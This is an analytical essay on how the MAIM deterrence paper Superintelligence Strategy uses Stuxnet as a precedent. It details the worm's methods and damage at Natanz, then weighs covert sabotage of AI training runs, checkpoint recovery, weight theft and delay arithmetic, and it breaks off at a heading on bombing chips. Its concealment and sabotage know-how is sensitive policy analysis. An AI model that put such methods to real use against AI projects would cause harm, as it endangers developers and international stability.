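# The Stuxnet precedent in Superintelligence Strategy's case for sabotaging rival AI projects

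## What does Superintelligence Strategy take from Stuxnet?

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that states will sabotage any rival AI project that threatens to dominate them, and that the expectation of sabotage can keep such projects from going ahead. It mentions Stuxnet as an example of the covert form this sabotage might take. Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. Most analysts attribute it to the United States and Israel, and it is probably the best-known case of one state using software to damage another's strategic project.

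Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang published Superintelligence Strategy in March 2025. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI. Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang was then running the data company Scale AI. The paper has a ten-page standard version and a 32-page expert version. It covers deterrence, keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists, and making AI chips domestically, but most of the debate since has been about deterrence.

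### The argument for MAIM

*Superintelligence Strategy* uses "superintelligence" to mean AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, including weapons research and AI research. Its case for deterrence begins with a dilemma, stated most plainly in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49*. A state that builds superintelligence can use it against rivals if it keeps control of the system, and endangers every state, including itself, if it loses control. Rivals are threatened either way, so they have a reason to interfere even before they know whether anyone can control such a system.

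The first branch depends on the claim that AI might remove a nuclear power's second strike, its ability to hit back after an attack. Nuclear powers leave each other alone largely because each has this ability. In the podcast episode *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, 2025), Hendrycks said that AI might make the oceans transparent enough to find missile submarines, locate mobile launchers on land, or produce a missile defence that works. A state with any of these could threaten a nuclear rival with much less fear of retaliation. Hendrycks later put less weight on particular weapons. In the essay *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue that what matters most is the leading state's ability to keep developing and fielding new breakthroughs faster than anyone else.

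Superintelligence Strategy argues that one state could get far ahead of close rivals through intelligence recursion, meaning AI research done fully by AI systems. On the podcast, Hendrycks imagined a company with some 200 researchers that suddenly has 100,000 first-rate artificial ones, working around the clock at a hundred times human speed. The numbers are illustrative, but they show why a lead of a few months might no longer be small. Recursion also raises the second branch of the dilemma, because AI systems would be designing their successors with very little human oversight. The paper therefore treats recursion as the main activity to deter. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, most projections allow months to years between the start of a recursion and superintelligence, which would leave rivals time to act.

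The next step in the argument is that rivals will not wait. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes would do little to reassure Russia, and a government that expects to lose its independence has little reason to be patient. *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a companion op-ed published in Time the week the paper was released, considers threats from both sides. If Beijing were on the verge of recursively improving AI, Washington might threaten cyberattacks on Chinese data centres. If Washington were on the verge, Xi Jinping might make a similar threat, and so might Vladimir Putin, who has little chance of developing such AI first.

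*Superintelligence Strategy* also argues that rivals have the means to disrupt large AI projects easily, because the data centres are too big to hide and security at most AI companies is lax. With both motive and means in place, any state that seeks AI dominance can expect sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction (MAD) of the nuclear age. They think it is developing by default, and that governments that understand this will not try for dominance. Wright, in *Mutually Assured AI Malfunction*, his introduction to a release-day conversation with Hendrycks, doubted that the standoff would be stable, because its rules are fuzzier than those of MAD.

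The argument is partly a forecast and partly advice, and the two can be hard to tell apart. In its closing questions and answers, Superintelligence Strategy denies that it advocates attacks. The op-ed calls for the United States to expand its cyberattack capabilities and to make clear that a destabilising project "will provoke retaliation". These positions are compatible, because a government can build a weapon and threaten to use it in the hope that it never has to. A historical precedent can support the forecast just by showing that states have done this sort of thing before, but to support the advice it must also show that the attack worked and that the consequences were bearable.

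### Stuxnet on the second rung

An escalation ladder is a ranked list of hostile steps, from spying up to open war, from which each side can work out what may follow if nobody backs down. The idea comes from Cold War strategy. The ladder that Hendrycks and colleagues draw up for AI has five rungs:

1. Espionage: intelligence agencies find out what a rival's AI project is doing.
2. Covert sabotage: insiders or hackers tamper with the project so that the victim does not notice the damage, or cannot tell it from an ordinary fault.
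3. Overt cyberattack: attackers disable a data centre or its power supply in a way that the victim can plainly see.
4. Kinetic attack: physical force, such as a missile or drone strike.
5. Broader hostilities: the conflict spreads to targets that have nothing to do with AI.

Any attack on a rival's AI project, from hidden tampering to missiles, is a "maiming attack" in the authors' vocabulary.

The authors would like the less escalatory forms of sabotage to be enough. On the podcast, Hendrycks called a kinetic strike extremely escalatory and pretty needless, since an attacker could instead disable the power plant next to a data centre. For the same reason, he wants data centres built far from cities, so that an attack on their power doesn't black out a population. He compared this to the Cold War idea of aiming nuclear weapons at military bases rather than cities. Superintelligence Strategy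 also argues that each side's readiness to sabotage rival AI projects should be "common knowledge", so that nobody mistakes a limited cyberattack for the start of a larger war.

Superintelligence Strategy mentions Stuxnet only once on its ladder, at the second rung, where it compares covert sabotage of an AI project to the worm, which "aimed to covertly sabotage" Iran's nuclear enrichment programme. The sentence appears in both the March and April 2025 versions of the paper, but the revision did not develop it into an argument.

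Where Superintelligence Strategy presents Stuxnet as a model for sabotaging AI projects, it says that the worm aimed to sabotage Iran's nuclear programme, but not whether it succeeded. An earlier passage about terrorism does claim a result, that the worm "damaged Iran's nuclear facilities". That passage is about the harm malicious actors could do, and it uses Stuxnet as an example of destructive hacking, not of restraining a rival state. The reader has to connect the two passages to find evidence of damage in the paper's case for sabotage.

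Superintelligence Strategy cites no source for either claim, and none of the 52 entries in its bibliography is a work on Stuxnet. The omission is minor for a famous episode mentioned in passing, and many strategy papers do the same, but it leaves the paper without a definite account of how much the worm destroyed or how long it delayed Iran. Much of the precedent's value depends on those details.

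Even on the most generous reading, Stuxnet supports only the second rung of the ladder. The higher rungs need their own precedents, because Stuxnet has no bearing on whether a state could openly knock out a rival's data centre and get away with it, or on what would happen after a missile strike.

### From one worm to the whole campaign against Iran

Stuxnet does not appear in the Time op-ed or the Center for AI Safety newsletter that explained MAIM to a wider public in the spring of 2025. Both rely on the parallel with MAD. Hendrycks did not mention Stuxnet on the podcast either, though he had plenty of time to do so. Asked there how MAIM relates to MAD, he said that he used the acronym largely as an allusion and that both involve shared vulnerability. He gave the electricity grid as another example. China could take down American power without much difficulty, he said, but the United States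 would probably do the same in return, so neither does.

Iran did come up once around that time, in an interview Hendrycks gave for the Daily Caller News Foundation's *Defense, Tech Leaders Warn AI Could Unleash A New Cold War*. He said that whether Iran gets the bomb depends on strategy, and drew a parallel with whether AI goes well. He was arguing that neither outcome is fixed in advance, and the comparison did not involve sabotage.

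In September 2025, Hendrycks and Khoja likened MAIM to the "ongoing US preemption" of Iran's efforts to develop nuclear weapons. They were answering critics who had objected that MAIM lacks what made MAD work. Under MAD, an attacker can count on a devastating reply and the victim knows whom to hit, and the critics saw no equivalent for attacks on AI projects. Hendrycks and Khoja answered that this was the wrong standard, because the parallel with MAD was pedagogical and the argument rests on the particular features of AI. MAD is built around retaliation, but they described MAIM as preemption, in which a state disrupts a rival's project because it sees an imminent threat, whether or not anyone has attacked it. On this view, it does not matter much if the victim never learns who was responsible, because the risk of losing the project can deter by itself.

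This was a change of emphasis, because the op-ed six months earlier had promised "retaliation" against destabilising projects, and retaliation was now no part of the mechanism. It also brought the argument closer to Stuxnet than the paper had. Stuxnet looks much more like preemption than like a nuclear exchange, since it secretly attacked a project before the project was finished, and nobody claimed responsibility. Hendrycks and Khoja did not mention it, though, or say which American operations they had in mind. American aircraft had bombed Iranian enrichment sites in June 2025, three months before the essay, so a reader that autumn would more likely have thought of that bombing than of a cyberattack. Bombing is a kinetic attack, two rungs above the one where the paper had put Iran.

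Khoja introduced a cross-posted copy of Hendrycks and Khoja by writing that it "perhaps does a better job" than Superintelligence Strategy of arguing for AI deterrence. If that is right, the stronger argument does not use Stuxnet, and instead cites Iran as an example of a long campaign by many different means.

The essay also holds MAIM to a more modest standard than MAD, which has helped to prevent nuclear war for most of a century. Hendrycks and Khoja hope that MAIM can hold off destabilising projects for some years, until states can move to an arrangement they can verify. By that standard, sabotage that only delays a programme would have some value, so the length of the delay at Natanz matters more than the paper's one sentence suggests.

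### What the precedent might show

A reader could take three lessons from Stuxnet, and each needs different evidence. The least demanding is that covert sabotage of a closely guarded strategic project is possible at all. Superintelligence Strategy asserts this if the two passages are read together, since they say that the worm was an attempt at covert sabotage and that it did damage. The paper leaves the scale of the damage open, so "possible" could mean that the attackers crippled the programme or that they broke some machines, which Iran then replaced.

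A second lesson would be that a state can sabotage a rival's project without starting a war. Superintelligence Strategy comes close to saying this about AI when it claims that some cyberattacks could severely disrupt a rival's project with "minimal diplomatic fallout". But this is a prediction about future attacks on data centres, and the paper does not cite Stuxnet as evidence for it. Readers who remember that Iran did not go to war over the worm may well draw the link themselves, and it is a reasonable one. It would still need an account of how Iran did respond, and some reason to think that a nuclear-armed great power would respond in the same way over a project it regarded as decisive.

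The third lesson, that covert sabotage deters, is the one MAIM most needs, but Superintelligence Strategy does not draw it from Stuxnet. The paper argues that the prospect of sabotage will deter bids for AI dominance because of the motives of rival states and the fragility of AI projects, and it takes its historical cases of deterrence from nuclear weapons and the power grid. There is no claim in the paper, the op-ed, the podcast or the September essay that Iran gave up or slowed its enrichment for fear of another worm. To use Stuxnet as evidence of deterrence, a reader would have to show that Iran's leaders changed their plans because of what they thought might come next, which is much harder to establish than broken centrifuges. The later comparison is also a problem for this lesson, because if the preemption of Iran's programme was still "ongoing" in 2025, some fifteen years after the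 discovery of Stuxnet, then sabotage may have set the programme back but had evidently not persuaded Iran to stop.

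## What did Stuxnet do to Iran's enrichment programme?

Stuxnet probably broke about 1,000 of the roughly 8,700 centrifuges installed at Natanz, most of them in late 2009 and early 2010, and Iran replaced them. The plant's output of enriched uranium rose during the same months. Analysts' estimates of how much time Iran lost still range from none to two years.

### The machines at Natanz

Natural uranium is more than 99% uranium-238 and only about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that can sustain a chain reaction. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235 to about 4% for most power reactors and about 90% for weapons. A gas centrifuge does this by spinning uranium hexafluoride gas so fast that the heavier molecules drift towards the wall, which leaves the gas near the middle slightly richer in uranium-235. One centrifuge enriches the gas very little, so engineers pipe many together into a cascade,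 where each stage passes its richer gas to the next. A cascade at Natanz had 164 centrifuges in 15 stages.

Iran's main centrifuge, the IR-1, was a poor machine. Iran Watch's *Beyond the IR-1* traces its design to the European enrichment company Urenco, from which A. Q. Khan stole it in the 1970s for Pakistan's nuclear programme. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2013), by Langner, a specialist in industrial control systems, is the most detailed public study of the attack. It estimates that Iran got at best half the IR-1's theoretical performance. Officials close to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors monitor the plant, said that up to 10% of the machines could fail in an ordinary year.

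Iran coped by building centrifuges faster than they broke. It also had a protection system that closed valves around a failing machine so the rest of the cascade could keep running. Broken centrifuges were therefore normal at Natanz, which gave an attacker good cover and makes it hard for outsiders to work out which breakages the attacker caused.

### Two ways to break a rotor

Stuxnet contained two separate attacks, which popular accounts tend to treat as one. Both reprogrammed the industrial controllers, the small computers that operate a plant's valves and motors.

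McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues found in *Stuxnet 0.5* that the older version of the attack was in circulation by November 2007 and in development perhaps two years before that. It closed valves so that gas pressure built up inside the centrifuges and strained their rotors, while it repeatedly played operators a 21-second recording of normal sensor readings. According to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013), it targeted six of the 18 cascades in a module, which could have damaged many centrifuges without destroying enough to make the operators suspicious.

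The newer attack, from 2009, changed the speed of the centrifuge rotors. An IR-1 normally spins at up to about 63,000 revolutions per minute. The worm commanded 84,600 for fifteen minutes. About a month later, it commanded the rotors to slow almost to a stop and speed up again, which takes them through speeds at which they vibrate and can break. Langner found that this version, which had no recording to play, suspended the normal control program, so any display reading from those controllers would have kept showing the last speed before the attack. This concealment was cruder, and Langner suspects that staff could have heard the machines slowing down if they had taken off their ear protection.

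The speeds are also the best evidence of the attackers' target. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, point out that the code returned motors to 1,064 cycles per second. An official from a government that follows Iran's programme had given their institute the same figure for the IR-1 centrifuge in 2008, before Stuxnet was publicly known. The maximum speed in the code is close to the highest the IR-1's aluminium rotor can withstand.

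### Olympic Games

In June 2012 David Sanger of the New York Times reported that the worm came out of Operation Olympic Games, a joint American and Israeli programme that began under George W. Bush in 2006 and that Barack Obama accelerated. Neither government has acknowledged the operation, although Langner remarks that Sanger seems to have easily found senior officials eager to boast about it.

Stuxnet was expensive to develop. In *A Cyber Disagreement* (Lindsay and Kello, 2014), a published exchange of letters, the political scientist Jon Lindsay cites a reported $300 million that the Bush administration authorised for joint covert projects against Iran's nuclear programme. That sum leaves out the expertise and infrastructure intelligence agencies already had. The security company Symantec guessed in its *Stuxnet Dossier* that five to ten core developers might have needed six months, plus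 testers and managers. Writing the code was probably the easier part. Langner argues that the attackers must have rehearsed on a working cascade of IR-1s filled with real uranium hexafluoride, because empty centrifuges respond quite differently. They also knew the plant in extraordinary detail, including facts about its equipment that the IAEA didn't know.

The control computers at Natanz had no internet connection, so somebody had to carry the worm inside. The early version could barely spread by itself, so Langner infers that the attackers could at first infect the machines of authorised staff directly. In January 2024 the Dutch newspaper de Volkskrant reported that an engineer working for Dutch intelligence had installed infected equipment at the plant. The attackers seem to have lost any such access by 2009, because the newer version could copy itself across local networks and USB sticks.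 Symantec traced its spread back to five organisations with a presence in Iran, the first infected on 23 June 2009. Langner thinks these were contractors whose engineers unknowingly took the worm into Natanz on their laptops.

### How the worm got out

By late September 2010, Symantec had detected about 100,000 infected computers, roughly 60% of them in Iran. Sanger attributes the worm's spread beyond Natanz to a programming error. In his account, an engineer's laptop picked up the worm inside the plant and released it when the engineer later went online.

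Langner says this cannot be true, because an infected controller held no code that could infect a laptop, and the worm did not spread to random targets over the internet. In his account, contractors at Natanz carried it to their other clients. Symantec's findings fit this explanation better. The company traced 12,000 infections back to ten starting points and concluded that the worm had escaped through the first victims' dealings with partner organisations. If that is right, the leak was hardly an accident, because the attackers had chosen a delivery method that was bound to infect bystanders, and they had the worm send back information about the computers it reached.

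VirusBlokAda, a small antivirus company in Belarus, reported the worm on 17 June 2010. Somebody had uploaded a sample of the older version to a public malware database in 2007, but no antivirus company had understood what it was. The newer version was much more conspicuous because it exploited four unpatched flaws in Windows and carried stolen digital certificates. The March 2010 release accounts for 69% of the infections that Symantec traced, so the attackers took their greatest risk of exposure after the worm had probably done most of its damage at Natanz. According to Langner, they also couldn't call off the attack, because they had no way to remove the code from controllers it had already infected.

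### What broke

Most of what outsiders know about the damage comes from the IAEA's quarterly reports, which give the number of cascades that are enriching uranium, under vacuum but idle, or neither. Albright and colleagues at the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group, used these reports to locate the trouble in A26, one of the plant's modules, which had 18 cascades.

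| IAEA data for A26 | Cascades enriching | Cascades disconnected |
|---|---|---|
| June 2009 | 12 | 0 |
| August 2009 | 10 | 0 |
| November 2009 | 6 | 0 |
| February 2010 | 6 | 11 |

The 11 disconnected cascades held 1,804 centrifuges. Albright and colleagues estimate that Iran removed and replaced about 1,000 machines, or 11% to 12% of the 8,692 installed across the plant when the number peaked in November 2009. *Iran's Natanz Nuclear Facility Recovered Quickly from Stuxnet Cyberattack* (Warrick, 2011) reports that over six months IAEA surveillance cameras recorded workers dismantling more than a tenth of the machines and then bringing in hundreds of new ones. Some press accounts say the worm destroyed a fifth of Iran's centrifuges, apparently because they divide the same 1,000 by the roughly 5,000 that were running at the time.

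The case for blaming Stuxnet is circumstantial but fairly good. A26 was doing well in June 2009, the month of the first infection that Symantec could date, and declined after that. At the ordinary failure rate of up to 10% a year, the plant should have lost at most about 430 machines in six months. Iran's president, Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, admitted in November 2010 that hostile software had caused problems for "a limited number of our centrifuges". A bad batch of parts could also have caused the breakage, but Albright and colleagues point out that this wouldn't explain why the machines took so long to fail.

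Albright and colleagues could not confirm that Natanz used the particular power supplies that the worm checked for before attacking, and they call Stuxnet only a "reasonable explanation". Langner says no outsider knows how many controllers it infected. The figure of 1,000 is best read as an estimate of how many centrifuges Iran replaced, most of which Stuxnet probably broke.

The output figures are harder to reconcile with a crippling attack. Iran's production of low-enriched uranium rose significantly between November 2009 and February 2010, when A26 was at its worst, and stayed at the higher rate for months. Operators may have given priority to the cascades that were still enriching and replaced broken machines there first. Albright and colleagues suspect that the attack did some harm despite the rise, because the plant was running far below what its centrifuges were designed to achieve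 and used more gas per kilogram of product between February and August 2010. Any such effect was temporary, since by October 2011 the ratio of product to gas was about what it had been in the summer of 2009, according to the Institute for Science and International Security (2011).

Iran also briefly stopped enrichment at Natanz in November 2010 and never said why. Albright, Stricker and Walrond (2010) asked in *IAEA Iran Safeguards Report* whether Stuxnet was responsible. The worm was public knowledge by then, so Iran may have stopped only to clean its computers.

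### How long was the delay?

American officials claimed that Stuxnet set the programme back eighteen months to two years, according to an Inquiries Journal article titled *Stuxnet*. Langner also estimates two years, but other estimates are closer to one year.

Ivanka Barzashka, then a researcher at King's College London, examined the IAEA data and found no delay. In *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?*, Barzashka (2013) calls the evidence of the worm's impact "circumstantial and inconclusive" and judges the 2009 version neither very effective nor well timed. Quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Did Stuxnet help rather than hinder Iran's nuclear program?*, Barzashka allowed that growth might have been faster without the worm, "but it is evident that there was no setback during that period". The Cato Institute quotes Lindsay's conclusion that Stuxnet produced at best "only a temporary slow-down in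 the enrichment rate itself".

These people mostly agree on the facts but measure Natanz against different baselines. Barzashka compares the plant with its own past, and finds that it kept growing. Anyone who reports a delay is comparing it with a Natanz that never had the worm, which nobody can observe. Albright's team took a middle position in a February 2011 update, quoted by the Iran Times. They thought that Stuxnet had delayed the centrifuge programme in 2010 and helped to slow its expansion, but had not stopped or even delayed the build-up of low-enriched uranium. They added that the loss looks more serious because Iran may have had materials for only 12,000 to 15,000 IR-1s in total and had already used a good part of them.

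The middle position seems the most defensible. Six of A26's cascades were still out of action in August 2010, at least six months after the breakage, so a delay of some months to a year in expanding the plant is quite believable. A two-year delay to the whole programme is harder to support. Part of that estimate comes from officials of a government that reportedly ran the operation, and it is not obvious how they could have separated the worm's effect from the programme's other problems. Iran was working with a poor design, and other governments had spent years interfering with its purchases of parts. Albright and colleagues credit that interference with a significant effect of its own.

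Barzashka goes further and argues that the worm may have helped Iran, by making the Iranians more careful about protecting their plants and by letting the world believe that the programme had suffered a major setback while Iran quietly carried on. The first effect is plausible, but the second is less so, because the United States and Europe imposed their harshest sanctions on Iran in 2012, which suggests they did not think the problem had gone away.

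Langner thinks the attackers could have done much more damage and held back on purpose. The pressure attack could have wrecked hundreds of centrifuges per controller at once, but Iranian engineers would then have found the cause fairly easily. The worm instead shortened the machines' lives and left the engineers doubting their own competence. Lindsay also notes the restraint but sees it as a weakness, because an attack that relied on secrecy could do only as much harm as its victims would attribute to bad luck.

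Langner thinks a massive strike would not have gained the attackers more time. In the summer of 2010 Iran was running about 4,000 centrifuges and had another 5,000 in stock. Destroying every machine in operation would have set the programme back by no more than the same two years. Pakistan lost some 4,000 centrifuges to an earthquake in 1981 and still developed nuclear weapons.

### Natanz after Stuxnet

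Iran's stock of low-enriched uranium grew from 839 kilograms in 2008 to 8,271 in 2013, according to the Cato Institute. Diplomacy finally reversed the growth. Iran froze parts of the programme under an interim agreement in November 2013. Under the full agreement of 2015, it took thousands of centrifuges out of service, several times as many as Stuxnet had broken, leaving about 5,000 enriching at Natanz. It also cut its stock of low-enriched uranium to 300 kilograms.

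The United States withdrew from the agreement in 2018, and Iran began to exceed its limits. Sabotage also resumed, this time with little subtlety. According to the Washington Institute, an explosion at Natanz in July 2020 set back centrifuge assembly by many months, and many suspected Israel. That November, the senior nuclear official Mohsen Fakhrizadeh died in an ambush on his motorcade.

In April 2021 another explosion cut the power at Natanz. Centrifuges need to slow down gradually, and Zetter explains in *Sabotage at Iranian Nuclear Plant Was Likely Meant to Permanently Damage Centrifuges* that they can shake themselves to pieces if the backup power fails too. JNS's *Natanz blast likely took 5000 centrifuges offline though its progression is troublesome* puts the number out of action at about five times Stuxnet's total. Within days Iran announced that it would enrich uranium to 60%, much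 closer to weapons grade than anything it had produced before. One of the analysts JNS interviewed thought that this made no material difference, for the time being, to how quickly Iran could build a bomb. Still, the announcement strongly suggests that sabotage had not discouraged the government.

Iran Watch's *Iran's Nuclear Timetable* later estimated that Iran might need only about a week to enrich enough uranium for five weapons, though it would still have had to make it into weapon components. In late May 2025 Iran was running about 18,000 centrifuges at three sites, two of them at Natanz. Israel and the United States bombed all three sites in June. Iran Watch presumes that the strikes destroyed many of the machines, but notes that Iran had also installed nearly 4,000 advanced centrifuges that were not yet running, some of which may be salvageable. More strikes followed in 2026.

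### The Israeli air strike

Besides setting Iran back, Olympic Games may have been meant to keep Israel from bombing Iran's nuclear sites. According to Sanger, Bush saw the operation as the only way to do that, and American officials brought the Israelis in partly to convince them that there was an alternative to bombing. Israel also had intelligence about Natanz that the operation needed.

If Stuxnet was meant to keep Israel from bombing Iran's enrichment plants, the length of the delay to the programme matters less. Israel did not bomb the plants in 2008, in 2010 or for a long time afterwards. Stuxnet could have helped prevent an attack even if it broke only 1,000 centrifuges, as long as Israeli leaders believed that it was working and that more sabotage was coming. The years it may have helped to keep free of an attack also gave sanctions, and then negotiations, time to take hold.

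However, it is hard to credit the worm with much of this restraint. Israel had many other reasons to hold off, including American opposition, the difficulty of destroying deeply buried sites, and fear of the war that might follow. The negotiations that began in 2013, and the agreement that followed, gave it another. Stuxnet was public by the summer of 2010, so at most it can explain restraint for the first few of those fifteen years. The country that held back was also an ally that knew all about the operation, while Iran, the target, kept enriching. By the time Israel did attack, Iran was running about twice as many centrifuges as it had installed at Natanz in 2009.

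## Would the same kind of sabotage work on an AI project?

A saboteur could probably slow a large AI project much as Stuxnet slowed Natanz, but the victim would recover more easily. AI companies produce their most capable models in training runs, which are computations that use thousands of chips at once and can take months. A covert attack would try to spoil the run, or the equipment it needs, and make the result look like ordinary bad luck.

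| | Natanz | A large AI project |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary failures | Up to 10% of centrifuges a year | Chips fail, and results vary from run to run |
| Scarce equipment | Materials for perhaps 12,000 to 15,000 centrifuges | Advanced chips from a handful of factories |
| Ways in | Contractors and insiders | Staff, suppliers and the internet |
| Measurement | Plant readings, which the worm could fake | Constant measurement, plus tests on saved copies |
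| Recovery | Build and install new machines | Restart from a saved copy |
| Copying the product | Impossible | Cheap and quick |
| Location | One plant with near-identical machines | Many sites and several companies |

### What the two targets have in common

Sabotage of an AI project could be mistaken for an ordinary fault, because faults are normal in AI training, as breakages were at Natanz. Chips and network links fail, and sometimes a run goes wrong for reasons the engineers never fully explain. Superintelligence Strategy adds that training is non-deterministic, so two runs with the same settings don't produce exactly the same model.

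It is also hard to forecast what a model will be able to do. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit, notes that developers have not been able to predict how good their next model will be at finding software flaws. Abecassis is arguing that governments would struggle to set clear limits on AI development, but the same uncertainty helps a saboteur, because a company with a disappointing model can't easily tell whether somebody tampered with it.

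Both projects also need equipment that is hard to replace. Hendrycks and Khoja think powerful states could block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years. But a blockade isn't much like Stuxnet, because nobody would mistake it for an equipment fault. Tampering with parts before they arrive is a closer parallel, and other governments had interfered with Iran's purchases for years. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report on the security of American AI development, warns that components could carry Chinese Trojan horses into US data centres.

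Getting inside an AI project would probably be easier than getting inside Natanz, where the control computers had no internet connection. According to *America's Superintelligence Project*, the leading American laboratories have major gaps in their cyber and physical security. The report also describes insiders as a big problem, citing the large share of Chinese nationals among the researchers and Beijing's record of using family and financial ties to recruit sources, including American citizens. Nationality is a poor predictor of who might betray an employer, and leaking secrets is less drastic than wrecking a colleague's work, but a saboteur needs only one or two willing people.

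A state with its own AI industry would have another advantage over Stuxnet's makers. It already trains models on equipment broadly similar to its rival's, so it knows a good deal about how training runs fail. Stuxnet's makers, if Langner is right, had to build a working cascade of Iranian-type centrifuges to rehearse on.

### Why an AI project would recover more easily

Engineers closely track a model's prediction error during training, and it should fall along a fairly smooth curve. Abecassis therefore expects developers to notice interference long before the run is over. The older version of Stuxnet hid its interference by playing the operators a recording of normal readings, but AI developers can also copy the model to another machine and test it there. Even then, a model could have a normal average error and be worse at some task that nobody had thought to test.

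The bigger difference is that AI developers regularly save checkpoints, which are copies of a model partway through training, so that an ordinary failure doesn't wipe out the whole run. If somebody sabotages the run, the developers can resume from a checkpoint saved before the tampering, using the same chips. Iran couldn't restore its damaged centrifuges this way, because a centrifuge with a broken rotor was scrap.

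A finished model is also easy to copy. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, points out that current models are files of weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. A company can keep copies of the file in several places, so a model can survive the loss of the data centre that produced it. Wildeford also thinks China could very likely steal a model if it wanted to. For a lagging state, theft is an alternative to sabotage that would help it catch up rather than just hold the leader back, though it would still need enough chips to make good use of what it stole.

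Natanz had thousands of near-identical machines in one plant, so the same code could attack all of them. AI chips come in different designs and belong to different organisations, and MIRI's essay argues that defenders could stop a spreading attack simply by turning off the power. This protects a country's AI industry better than any particular run, because a large run usually needs thousands of similar chips with fast connections between them, and a saboteur who wants to hit only the leading project doesn't have to reach the rest.

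### The 11% objection

Abecassis cites Stuxnet itself as evidence that such attacks fall short. According to the essay, the worm likely affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have, and an attack on AI hardware would likely provide "only a slowdown".

The 11% figure is slightly misleading because it matches Albright and colleagues' estimate of the share of all installed centrifuges that Iran replaced, not the share of those the worm could reach. If the attackers held back, as Langner thinks, it is also a poor guide to the most that such code could destroy. It is a better guide to how much damage an attacker can do and still hope that the victim blames bad luck. Superintelligence Strategy cites the worm for that kind of sabotage, so I think the objection mostly holds.

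Abecassis also draws on two tabletop exercises, Superintelligence Rising and AI 2027, in which players act out an AI race. The American and Chinese sides commonly sabotaged each other's projects in secret, but both kept making progress, only more slowly. Abecassis had not yet seen a game in which espionage, cyberattacks or even missile strikes stopped AI development, but admits that this is a limited sample. The outcome of such games also depends heavily on what the organisers assume about sabotage.

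Six cascades at Natanz were still out of action at least six months after the breakage, which contradicts some sceptics' stronger claim that cyberattacks can't reliably disable anything for more than days or weeks. But those cascades had lost physical machines. The claim probably does hold for an attack that spoils only software or data, as long as somebody notices it quickly.

Another objection is that these attacks work only once, because each one reveals a flaw that the victim then repairs. After a few incidents, AI companies might disconnect their most sensitive computers from the internet, restrict what each employee can see and start screening staff properly. Stuxnet supports this objection only in part. Its Windows flaws lost most of their value once the worm became public, but antivirus companies had already overlooked an older version for years. Attackers can keep using a flaw until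 the victim finds it, which may take a long time. Iran became more cautious after 2010, but that didn't prevent the later explosions at Natanz.

Hendrycks and Khoja, replying to Abecassis and other critics, argue that AI projects are vulnerable. They repeat the paper's points about lax security and exposed data centres, and add that hardware supply chains are fragile. Their most important point is that fixing these weaknesses soon would take a lot of time and effort that a company could otherwise spend on staying competitive. The threat of an attack could therefore slow a project even if no attack came.

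This argument is good on how easily attackers could get in and what a company would have to give up to keep them out, but it doesn't address recovery. A company with lax security can still go back to last week's checkpoint, and developers already save checkpoints in case of ordinary failures. Protecting against spies and insiders would be a much greater burden. Hendrycks expects many researchers at American laboratories to fail to get a security clearance, so a company that required one would lose some of its best people.

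An AI project's vulnerability to sabotage would also depend partly on its government's choices. Hendrycks and Khoja advise states not to harden their AI projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. A government that followed this advice would leave its projects easier to sabotage than they had to be. If it hardened them anyway, covert attacks could become much harder within a few years.

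### How much time would an attack cost?

The effect of sabotage depends heavily on when the victim discovers it. As a hypothetical example, suppose a training run takes 100 days, the developers save a checkpoint at the end of each day, and tampering begins on day 40. Once they discover the tampering, they need ten days to work out what happened.

| Invented case | Training days lost | Days of diagnosis | Total delay |
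|---|---|---|---|
| Developers find the tampering at the end of day 55 and restart from day 39 | 16 | 10 | 26 |
| They find it at the end of day 100 and restart from day 39 | 61 | 10 | 71 |
| They find it at the end of day 55, can't tell when it began, and start again from nothing | 55 | 10 | 65 |

Suppose the attackers instead destroy 11% of the chips before the run starts, roughly the share of centrifuges that Iran replaced. If training speed is proportional to the number of chips, the run takes 100 ÷ 0.89, or about 112 days. The 12-day delay is less than half as long as the delay in the mildest tampering case. Stuxnet was designed to break machines, but an attacker on an AI project might gain more time by leaving the chips alone and making the developers doubt their results. If the developers never discover the tampering, there may be no delay, but they end up with a worse model.

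These delays look small beside most estimates of the American lead over China. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests leading Chinese models, put the gap at about eight months when it evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, had overall capabilities similar to those of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released six months earlier. Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* (November 2026), estimates the lead at six to nine months and adds that the United States has roughly seven times as much computing capacity as China.

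Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* gives a much lower estimate, two to three months. It cites market data, including a ranking of the models people use most. Popularity depends on price as well as capability, so the estimates of six months or more are probably more accurate.

To make up a six-month lead, China would need to cause about seven delays of 26 days, or three of 71, and keep deceiving the Americans each time. Even that would be enough only if there were a single leading project. In Wang's account, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are all ahead of their Chinese counterparts, so wrecking one company's run would reduce the American lead only to that of the next company. But if the gap is two to three months, one act of tampering that goes unnoticed until the end of a run could remove most of the leading company's advantage. A delay might also matter more during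 an intelligence recursion, when a month could bring far more progress than it does now.

### Bombing the chips

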